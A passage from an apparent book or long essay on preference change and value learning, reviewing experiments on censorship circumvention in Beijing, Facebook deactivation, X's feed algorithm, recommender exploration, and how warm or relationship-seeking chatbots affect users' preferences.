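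Outside evidence can shift as well. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may shape both people's lives and the aspirations by which they judge them. Residents of Ljubljana might report being happier because the centre is more pleasant, or because they have come to expect less from a journey across town. The fall in noise and exhaust fumes is the safest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but it covers only a small part of what the protesters and the later supporters cared about.

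## Students in Beijing given an uncensored internet

In an experiment, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing a way around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and followed them for 18 months alongside similar students who didn't get it. This comparison group gave evidence of what the students would have wanted without access. Ljubljana had no such group, because closing its centre to cars affected everyone at once. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports that free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Temporary encouragement did, and the students kept reading after it ended. The detailed figures come from an earlier draft with the same title (Chen and Yang, 2018).

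### The four groups

In November 2015 the researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them from an elite university, for a study of students' beliefs and behaviour in an age of globalisation. They didn't mention censorship tools when recruiting, so nobody signed up to get one. It turned out that 331 of the students already used such a tool. Chen and Yang tracked these existing users separately and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

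| Group | Students | Activated the tool | Minutes a week on the New York Times after encouragement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 185 | no tool given | not observed |
| Encouragement only | 328 | no tool given | not observed |
| Access only | 313 | 55% | 0.5 |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | 68% | 3.9 |

The reading times are averages over everyone in the group, counting students who never activated the tool as zero.

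Students in the two access groups won, as a lottery prize, an 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market for opening blocked websites. It normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked websites and showed how differently foreign outlets reported some events. For the next two, they received four rounds of news quizzes. Students earned $2.50 a round for correct answers, which they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. The encouragement-only group got the same messages but not the tool.

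The tool's server logged every foreign site the students visited, and the students knew this. Surveys at the start, after six months and at the end covered their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans. The researchers measured willingness to pay by having students choose between a month's subscription to a circumvention tool and various sums of money. They carried out some of these choices, picked at random, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

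### Reading and paying

Nearly half of the access-only group never activated a free tool. The announcement probably did not cause this, because 86 per cent of the students who won a video-streaming subscription in the same lottery activated it within a week. Regular users in the access-only group spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, roughly half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news, and that share did not grow over time.

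The newsletters made no difference to reading either. Once the quizzes began, students in the encouraged group who had activated the tool read the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading for the year after the payments stopped. Regular users of the tool in this group averaged about 8 minutes a week over that year, compared with 12.9 minutes for the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States. The students also spent more time on Wikipedia, though they weren't paid to visit it, but they didn't start reading other foreign news sites.

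Willingness to pay for a circumvention tool rose by $1.05 a month in the encouraged group, or 34 per cent, implying an increase from about $3.10 to about $4.10. When the free subscriptions ran out, Chen and Yang offered the tool to everyone for $4.50 a month. In the encouraged group, 23 per cent bought it, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in the control group. In total, 52 per cent of the encouraged group either bought it or said they would buy another tool.

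These payments are an imperfect measure of demand for news. Nearly 21 per cent of the access-only students also intended to renew, though they had read almost no foreign news, so some of the encouraged students were presumably also paying for access to Google and YouTube. The reading logs are better evidence that demand for news had risen.

### What else changed

By the end, the students with both access and encouragement correctly answered about 0.9 more of the seven questions on recent censored events. They did no better on events the Chinese media had covered. They were also 42 per cent more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan, though almost none claimed to have heard of a protest the researchers had invented.

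On a scale from 0 to 10, exposed students rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower than unexposed students did, and their satisfaction with its handling of the economy 1.25 points lower. About 21 per cent of unexposed students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and exposure raised this share by 13.5 percentage points. Exposed students talked about politics more with their friends but were no more likely to report having joined a protest.

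None of this shows that the students' lives went better. After six months, the exposed students were slightly more afraid of criticising the government in public, perhaps because they had read about people it had punished. Judging the experiment by the students' welfare would require weighing that fear and their lower satisfaction against the value of knowing more.

### What a value learner would have concluded

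Suppose a value learner had to decide whether to show these students foreign news. If it learned from the access-only group, it would have 18 months of records in which students could read the New York Times for free and didn't. The usual revealed-preference methods would treat each further month as more evidence that the students didn't want foreign news. If the learner instead used data from the encouraged group after the quizzes, it would conclude that many students did want foreign news and would recommend it.

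The experiment assigned students to the two groups at random, so the groups would on average have behaved alike if treated alike. The access-only group's refusals were therefore weak evidence of what those students would want after a few visits. More refusals would not have made that evidence stronger, because the students had access without exposure for the whole period. The refusals were still good evidence of what the students wanted at the time, and a designer who thinks pre-exposure preferences should decide could accept all of this and leave the students alone.

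Neither the students' earlier preferences nor their later ones can be generalized to the whole group. Before the experiment, none of the students in the encouraged group had bought a tool to bypass censorship, but they would have paid about $3 a month for one, so they weren't wholly indifferent to an open internet. Afterward, nearly half of them neither bought a tool nor planned to. A system that applied the group's later preference to everyone would be acting on a preference that many students never acquired.

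The choice of target would matter a lot at the scale of a university. Chen and Yang simulated a whole student body and estimated what share could correctly answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of offshore financial records that China censored. Free access for everyone raised the share by 3 percentage points, and adding the encouragement raised it by another 30, to 98 per cent.

### How much of the change was learning

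Chen and Yang favour an explanation based on learning. They model each student as facing a one-armed bandit, the economists' name for a repeated choice between a safe option and one whose value she can discover only by trying it. Chinese news gives her a known benefit, u(D), each period. The benefit of foreign news in period t, u(t), is uncertain. The value of trying foreign news is:

Ω = max over N of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ · u(t)] / E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹]

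Both sums run from period 1 to N, the period in which she gives up on foreign news, and β measures how much she cares about later periods. Ω is the best average benefit she can expect from trying foreign news and stopping when it disappoints her. If Ω is no greater than u(D), she reads Chinese news and learns nothing about foreign news, so she makes the same choice in every later period, even if foreign news is free. A few paid visits can raise her estimate enough to change her choice.

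The model fits the behaviour of all four groups, but only if many students were very pessimistic about foreign news. Suppose Chinese news is worth 5 a week to a student, foreign news is worth either 8 or 2, and she would learn which after reading it for a week. If foreign news is bad, she loses 3 once by trying it. If it is good, she gains 3 a week for 78 weeks, or 234. If she cares equally about every week, she should try it unless she thinks the chance that it is good is below 1 in 79. Most students are unlikely to have been so sure that it was bad. Some may have been impatient or needed several visits to form a view, and others may never have thought about whether to try it.

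The surveys provide more direct evidence of learning. Students estimated how much more they would learn from foreign reports of an event they had already read about in the Chinese press. The control group's estimates stayed low, while those of the exposed students rose. The exposed students also read for longer in weeks when the New York Times carried more stories that the Chinese media had left out. In the week the Panama Papers appeared, they read for about two and a half times as long as usual. This suggests that they were looking for particular information, since habit alone would not produce such peaks.

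However, knowing more did not reliably improve the students' forecasts. After six months, exposure had lowered their forecast of China's economic growth in 2016 by 1.3 percentage points to 6.3 per cent, which brought it closer to the actual figure of 6.7 per cent. By the end, exposure had also lowered their forecast for the Shanghai stock index by 317 points to 3,046. The index closed the year at 3,307, so their forecast would have been much closer without the exposure. Besides learning facts, the students had probably picked up a gloomier outlook than those facts fully justified.

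Some of the results look more like a change in taste. At the six-month survey, the exposed students had become more interested in politics and more inclined to think that abortion and legalising same-sex marriage were justified. New information may have contributed to these moral views, but the students hadn't simply learned a censored fact that settled the questions.

The persistent reading could also be partly habit. Chen and Yang tested one version of this by telling half of the encouraged group when their free subscription would expire. People who foresee that a habit will become expensive might avoid forming it, but these students used the tool as much as the others. Chen and Yang call this a weak test, and it can't detect habits that people form without thinking ahead. They acknowledge that their experiment wasn't designed to separate learning from changes in preference. Elster's test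 of moving people back would have helped, but the last survey came just after the subscriptions expired, too soon to show whether the interest would fade.

Learning probably explains much of the increase in reading, since the students had underrated something they later found useful. It explains the changes in their moral and political attitudes less convincingly. A value learner could therefore reasonably trust the students' later judgment about whether foreign news is worth reading, without treating their later politics as a correction of their earlier views.

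### The objection that encouragement is influence

Chen and Yang influenced what students discovered by choosing one newspaper, paying students to visit it and picking the stories for the quizzes. The stories included wealth inequality, labour unrest and polluted groundwater. They say they deliberately chose "somewhat negative" topics about China to draw attention to material that students might find interesting and couldn't easily find in the Chinese press. But a company could run the same scheme for a partner's website and present the lasting rise in visits as proof that it had uncovered what its users wanted.

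The encouragement-only group provides a partial answer. These students received the same messages and hardly changed, so it was reading the newspaper that made the difference, not just the researchers' apparent approval of foreign news. This doesn't show that the reading was neutral. Chen and Yang say they can't tell whether foreign media persuaded the students or gave them objective information, because they have no independent measure of the truth.

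A fairer trial would offer several outlets, including Chinese ones, pick the stories at random, and tell students beforehand that the reading might change their views. If they still went on reading afterwards, it would be harder to blame the researchers' selection. A designer who rejects any encouragement has to accept the result of the access-only group, in which students could choose but almost none learned what they were choosing between.

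### Whether censorship produced the earlier indifference

The usual reply to this objection is that influence had shaped the students' earlier preference too. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang points out that a generation of Chinese students grew up with a blocked internet, and suggests that this could itself have kept demand for foreign information low. Chinese websites had filled the gap, and many people felt these met their needs. Chen and Yang add that state campaigns about the bias of Western media may have made students underrate foreign news.

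The reply is persuasive against anyone who treats the students' earlier preference as their natural state. The control group's preferences developed without the experiment, but still under censorship. A value learner that used them as a baseline for natural drift would preserve the censor's influence on the students while trying to avoid influencing them itself.

Chen and Yang randomly assigned exposure, but every student had grown up with the Great Firewall, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their indifference came from censorship. People in countries with a free press also ignore good newspapers, and Chen and Yang expect that temporary encouragement could raise news reading there too. Even if censorship did cause the indifference, that wouldn't show that a value learner should serve the later preference, since the quizzes and the New York Times helped form it.

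The origin of a preference matters most when someone has kept it in place by hiding relevant facts. A student who skips foreign news because she thinks the Chinese press has told her everything important is like the listener who was mistaken about jazz, except that the censor has an interest in keeping her mistaken. In a companion paper, Chen and Yang found that students in the control group expected people without circumvention tools to do as well on news quizzes as people who used them. Asking these students whether they felt uninformed would not have revealed the problem, because they didn't know that people who used the tools knew more.

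Evidence from outside the experiment suggests that people can overcome this indifference without being paid. Chen and Yang cite work by Hobbs and Roberts on the sudden blocking of Instagram in China in 2014. Many users got circumvention tools and then browsed other blocked sites for the first time, without anyone choosing a set of gloomy stories for them.

Exposure to foreign media can also make people more supportive of their own government. Chen and Yang cite a study by Kern and Hainmueller that found that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of the East German regime. Anyone who sides with the Beijing students' later views because the students had by then seen more of the alternatives should be equally willing to side with the East German viewers.

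## Experiments on users of Facebook, X and YouTube

Chen and Yang gave students something they had hardly used before. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did the reverse in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid frequent Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and compared them with similar users who carried on as usual.

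### Four weeks without Facebook

The researchers asked users to state the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then randomised only users whose answer was below $102, so the comparison leaves out those who valued Facebook most.

Without Facebook, people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. They also reported higher well-being, though only by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after they were free to use Facebook again, they were still using it over a fifth less than the comparison group. The payment they wanted for staying off it had also fallen, by up to 14 per cent.

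Economists use such payments to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from something beyond what it costs them. Facebook is free to use, so the whole payment counts as surplus. Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional metrics may overstate this benefit, since people valued Facebook less after going without it. This assumes that the later valuation is more accurate. But a month off Facebook is also exposure to life without it, which could have informed people's preferences or changed them. People may have learned that they would miss Facebook less than they expected, in which case the initial $100 valuation was a mistake. Or they may have lost the habit of checking it and so had less to give up by staying off, in which case both valuations were accurate when people gave them.

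Mill would prefer the later valuation, because these users had recently lived both ways. But they had also become less informed about the news, and like the students in Beijing, they may not have noticed what they were missing.

Suppose a law would shut Facebook for four weeks and give each user some other benefit worth $93. A user who would need $100 to give up Facebook for that long opposes the law. After a month away she would need only $86, so she supports it. This has the same structure as Sunstein's example of residents who value clean air more when they already have a right to it. But few decisions depend on whether she values Facebook at $86 or $100, so choosing between her earlier and later preferences matters much less here than it does for the jazz listener.

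Both before and after a break from Facebook, people wanted a substantial payment to stay off it, even though the break made them slightly happier on average. Perhaps they wanted Facebook more than they enjoyed it, or perhaps they cared about things that a well-being survey misses, such as keeping up with the news. A designer who serves preferences would leave most of them on Facebook, whether she used their preferences from before or after the break, while one who serves well-being might suggest a break.

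Anyone who defends a new feature because users come to value it should also take seriously evidence that users value a service less after a break from it. Companies have a commercial reason to run experiments that introduce features and not experiments that ask users to take a break.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, with the newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that added posts from other accounts and reordered the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement.

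They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, assigned each of them at random to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest on the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one on people who turned the algorithm on and one on people who turned it off:

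| Percentage in the final survey or account data | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Find investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
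| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Follow a political activist | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

Turning the algorithm on changed every measure in the table, although the change in the last row fell just short of statistical significance. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. Across all the questions on policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't affect which party they identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or their well-being.

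Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common, and posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common. People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds. If these people had switched back to the chronological feed at the end, conservative accounts' share of its posts would have been 60 per cent higher than if they had never left it.

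Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. Long-time users had already followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and they kept seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. Deactivating Facebook also stops people seeing the accounts they follow, which may be why it reduced polarisation when switching feeds did not.

However, nobody in the study turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the study doesn't directly show that the change is irreversible. The people who turned it off had been on the default feed, while those who turned it on had earlier chosen to avoid it. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. Turning the algorithm off may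 have had little effect because it had never much affected the politics of its long-time users.

Elster would suggest moving the same people back to their old feed, but that feed would now include posts from accounts they had followed since leaving it. To restore the old conditions, the researchers would also have to undo those follows.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from learning. The students in Beijing could answer more questions about censored events, but the experiment on X mainly measured opinions and behaviour. The algorithm showed people fewer posts from news organisations, which makes it somewhat less likely that they became better informed. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, who were probably already more inclined to agree with conservative posts.

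The asymmetry also makes it harder to measure a system's influence. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta turned off the algorithms of some Facebook and Instagram users and found no change in their political attitudes. A designer who ran only that test might conclude that a feed had no influence. Carroll and colleagues' baseline of inaction doesn't solve this problem, because for most users of X, doing nothing means leaving the algorithm on.

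### Exposing people first and asking them afterwards

Suppose a value learner doesn't know whether a new feed would suit a user, so it plans to show her the feed for seven weeks and then ask whether she wants to keep it. This sounds cautious, because the system can remove the feed if she doesn't like it.

The plan depends on being able to take it back. Say that, judged by her present preferences, the feed is equally likely to be 3 points better for her than the old one or 3 points worse. If she can undo the trial, she keeps the gain and avoids the lasting loss:

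½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5

The trial is then worth running unless the seven weeks themselves cost her more than 1.5. If she can't undo it, it is worth:

½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0

If the trial has any downside during the seven weeks, it is no longer worth the risk. A system that assumes its trials are reversible will therefore run too many of them.

It may also never find out that a trial went badly. If the feed has changed her politics, she will answer the question according to her new politics and may well ask to keep the feed. The accounts she has followed are weaker evidence of what she wants than they seem, because although she chose each one, the algorithm had a large part in deciding which ones she came across.

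As with the villager, the remedy is to tell the user what to expect and ask her before the trial whether she accepts it. The forecast could come from a few volunteers and an unexposed comparison group, or from a simulation. On X, the system might tell her that the feed moves about five people in a hundred towards a more conservative answer on some questions. Many users would probably accept that risk. Someone who refused would give the system information that it couldn't get from her after her views had changed.

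### How recommenders look for new interests

Some recommenders deliberately show people things unlike what they usually choose. Engineers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means recommending more of what a user already responds to. Minmin Chen's team at Google tested several methods of exploration on what they describe as a commercial platform serving billions of users, presumably YouTube (Chen, Wang et al., 2021, *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*). They began with a system that used each user's history to choose items, with the goal of maximising the expected total reward from that user's activity over time.

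One method added a bonus for spreading recommendations more evenly over everything available. Another gave extra credit for discoveries:

R′ = c · R if the item reveals a new interest, and R′ = R otherwise

R is the reward that follows a recommendation, with later rewards discounted, and c is greater than 1. In the live test, c was 4. The engineers sorted items into 10,000 topic clusters and counted an interest as new if the user hadn't responded to anything in that cluster during the previous seven days. If jazz is new to a listener, a jazz track with a reward of 0 scores 4 × 0 = 0, so the system gains nothing by recommending unfamiliar music she ignores. A jazz track with a reward of 1 scores the same as a familiar pop track with a reward of 4.

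Spreading recommendations more evenly made them more varied but didn't significantly improve the team's main measure, which they say captures users' overall enjoyment of the platform. Rewarding the system for discoveries of new topics did improve that measure over a six-week test, and users also came back on more days. These gains came even though the system had become slightly worse at predicting what people would choose. Its score on the standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.063 in offline tests. When the team rewarded the system for finding new content providers instead of new topics, the enjoyment measure didn't change.

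Some of these discoveries did not expose users to anything new. Chen and colleagues looked for interests previously unknown to the recommender, which the user may have known about all along. If the system looked back only a week, a listener who returned to jazz after a fortnight could count as discovering it. In their data, 19 per cent of the recorded choices earned the bonus when the system looked back a week, but only 12 per cent did when it looked back a year. More than a third of the choices that counted as new over a week therefore involved topics that the person had responded to within the past year.

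In later work, the team studied exploration of new videos rather than new interests. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on one of the largest short-form video platforms, presumably YouTube Shorts. It explains that ordinary tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement or a negative one, partly because the benefits take a long time to appear. An ordinary test also recommends from the same pool of videos to both groups of users, so if exploration helps a video become popular in one group, the other group benefits too and the test misses the gain.

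To avoid this, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own set. In one group, they reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete with the other videos. Over three months, about 50 per cent more videos in this group passed each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive responses.

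A separate experiment tested whether viewers benefited from a larger choice of videos. For four weeks, the researchers hid a random share of the platform's videos from some users. The number of "satisfied daily active users" in that group fell, and the loss grew over time. This number counts people who use the platform on a given day and have an interaction that a model, drawing on satisfaction surveys, predicts they found satisfying. In a third experiment, the system gave uncertain videos more of a chance:

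score ~ N(m, v)

Here m is the system's prediction for a video and v is its uncertainty about that prediction. The system draws a random score from this distribution for each video and ranks the videos by score. A video with a middling prediction and a large v sometimes gets a high score, and people's responses to it then reduce the uncertainty. Over six weeks, this method raised the number of satisfied daily active users, and people responded positively to 1.25 per cent more topics.

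### Who gets to judge the exploration

Chen and colleagues also count it as a success when casual users become core users, moving from low to high activity. Like enjoyment, return visits and predicted satisfaction, this measure records how people behave after the system has shown them something new. None of these measures includes a user's earlier opinion of what she might become. The original jazz listener would count as a success on all of them if she kept coming back for jazz, and so would Bob if he returned every day for conspiracy theories. X's algorithm also raised engagement, and a team that looked only at engagement would have called it a success and missed the effect on users' politics.

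The experiments are better than a survey that asks exposed users whether they are glad, because they compare how much exposed people enjoy the platform with how much unexposed people do. This is Bykvist's rule, and it has the same weakness here. If exploration makes people more generous with their approval, or easier to please, that counts as better service under this comparison.

Bykvist gave arguments for his rule, whereas the engineers adopt a version of it through their choice of metrics and argue only that exploration raises those metrics. This is understandable in engineering papers, since a platform can easily observe people's later behaviour but not what they would have thought of it in advance. But it puts the later self's preferences ahead of the earlier self's, and nothing in the experimental results supports that choice.

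Users rarely get a chance to object to an experiment beforehand. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a widespread practice of mixing exploratory items into a list and disguising them as ordinary recommendations, and investigates ways to collect feedback without deceiving people. A music service could label two tracks in a playlist as experiments and let the listener turn them off. She would then at least know, before hearing them, that the service was experimenting on her.

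These metrics also omit the views of people who leave. Suppose 60 of a platform's 100 users are satisfied on a typical day. Exploration wins over 10 of the others and annoys another 10 so much that they quit. The platform now has 70 satisfied users out of 90, up from 60 per cent to 78 per cent, so the test looks like a clear success. Nobody asks the 10 who quit what went wrong, and their departure doesn't reduce either figure because they weren't satisfied to begin with.

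If a satisfied user leaves, the count falls by the same amount whether she was driven away or found something better to do. The people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks would have counted as losses every day, although on average they felt slightly better. Allcott and colleagues found this improvement because they kept surveying people who had stopped using the platform.

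## Talking to an AI: what people want before and after

A woman who wants to talk to a person about something upsetting may find nobody free at midnight and use a chatbot instead, and the conversation may change whom she turns to next time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments on this situation. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with another participant or with an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one or the other, regardless of preference, and told them which it was.

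Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listeners and the AI got the same basic instruction to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, participants said whether they would want to talk to a human stranger or an AI the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected this choice both for people who had first chosen the AI and for people who had first chosen a human.

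### What five minutes taught each group

Most people in each group chose the kind of partner they had just had. A follow-up survey would therefore have seemed to support either assignment, which is mutual endorsement at the level of a group. Shi and colleagues emphasise the movement towards AI, but the numbers of people in each group suggest that talking to a person changed more minds:

| Percentage choosing AI | Talked to the AI | Talked to a person |
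|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 68 | 62 |
| For next time | 70 | 46 |

The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly and the assignment wasn't perfectly random. Anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead. Still, the AI conversations seem mostly to have left people's preferences unchanged, while the human ones shifted many people's preferences away from AI.

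Much of this looks like learning. Participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the AI rated its support about 1.1 points higher than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger about 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, though no more supportive. Those who had wanted a human and got one were a little disappointed by the support.

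So each conversation corrected a pessimistic belief about one option and left beliefs about the other unchanged. Delaney and colleagues' model of people who stay pessimistic about goods they haven't tried would predict something similar. Nobody in the experiments talked to both, so none of the participants would qualify as one of Mill's judges. Someone who did might have raised her opinion of both and gone back to her original choice. A fairer trial would give each person both conversations, in random order, before asking which they prefer.

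People's initial preferences also affected how they experienced the conversation. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they didn't rate the conversation higher for empathy or enjoyment. An automated check found the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen it, so the AI hadn't treated them any worse. A company that tests a chatbot only on people who chose to use it will therefore overestimate how much everyone else would like it.

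### A month of daily conversations

Talking to a stranger for five minutes is a poor substitute for talking to a friend, and a choice made right afterwards may not last. Shi and colleagues also report a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one answer, and the human could be someone they knew.

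| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after (%) | Would choose a human, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 → 34.4 | 80.5 → 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |
| Everyone | 25.4 → 31.9 | 82.1 → 76.5 |

Daily use alone didn't make people want to confide in an AI, since preferences hardly changed in the group that discussed non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The open-ended group complicates this a little, because it shifted towards AI nearly as much as the personal group did. An automated classifier labelled fewer than 10 per cent of the open-ended group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43 per cent of the personal group's. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough to change people's preferences.

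After the month, about three-quarters of participants would still choose a human. In the short experiments, about two-thirds had preferred the AI to a stranger before talking to either. Both answers can be sincere, because "a human" meant different people in the two questions. A value learner that asks someone whether she prefers humans or AI will learn little unless it also finds out which humans she means.

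The study enrolled 2,539 people, and the 981 are those who remained after the researchers excluded anyone who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out. Nobody tracked whom participants actually confided in, so all of these figures reflect stated choices.

Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed empathy were more likely to choose AI at the end and less likely to choose a human. But people who share more of their problems also receive more sympathy, so this doesn't show that the sympathy caused the shift. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in warmth.

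### When wanting and liking come apart

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations:

A′ = A + λv

A stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v is the vector, and λ sets how much of v to add. A positive λ made the chatbot joke, express feelings and show a personal interest in the user, behavior the researchers call relationship-seeking. A negative λ made it cold and formal. They used five settings of λ, from −1 to +1. Tests with simulated requests suggested that users couldn't undo the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

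The two trials involved 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or government policy. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

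Attachment, by contrast, grew during the month. Each week, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over. Agreement rose faster among people with the warm versions, and averaged 6 points higher for them. These people also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection showed no discernible benefit from the warmth. Warmth made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but that effect shrank too.

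Kirk and colleagues interpret this with a distinction from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. They usually go together, but a gambler can feel more and more drawn to a machine that she enjoys less and less. The researchers measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found each conversation, and wanting by the weekly question about sadness. They then sorted participants by whether each had risen or fallen over the month:

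| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 per cent who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less have conflicting post-exposure preferences. A value learner that counts how often such a person returns could infer that she should have more of it, while one that uses her ratings would infer that she should have less. The proposal to serve the later self therefore needs to specify which of these preferences to serve.

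That 23 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because even a slight drift in someone's scores was enough to put them in a category. Warmth had a modest effect on the percentage. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting it more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version were compared with policy conversations with a cold one.

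Sadness at the end of the week is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad to lose something because they like it. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye. Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Averaged across settings, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones. The evidence that wanting and liking separated is fairly good for the group and much weaker for any one person.

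Liking shouldn't automatically override wanting, because people often have good reasons to want things they don't enjoy, such as visiting a difficult relative in hospital. In such cases they could name some other good that they want it for. Such a good is hard to find in this trial, because the warm versions were no more helpful and brought no measurable improvement in health or social life. Questionnaires can miss things, as the Facebook experiment showed with people's knowledge of the news, so a designer should ask users what they get from the conversations before overriding them. If they can't say, and they like the conversations less each week, more frequent use is a weak reason to offer more.

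Developers often train chatbots on users' ratings of a single conversation. The warm versions had their largest advantage at that point, so Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve in the long run. Ratings after a month of use would capture the decline, but they would still come only from the later self.

### How long a shift lasts

Both month-long studies took their last measurements at the end of the month, when any effect of daily use was probably near its strongest. Elster's test of moving people back would require surveying them again after a month without the chatbot. Among people who talked to Kirk and colleagues' chatbot only once, whether it was a warm or a cold version made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later. So the large gap that Shi and colleagues found straight after five minutes might also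 fade.

Some effects fade much sooner. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas in one session and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

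After talking to the AI, people gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the readers in the comparison group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, mainly because the people who had talked to the AI rated values such as personal success higher. The gap had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which they handled without AI. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers, whose answers had been drifting slowly toward personal interests throughout. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have mistaken some of this drift for a lasting effect of the AI.

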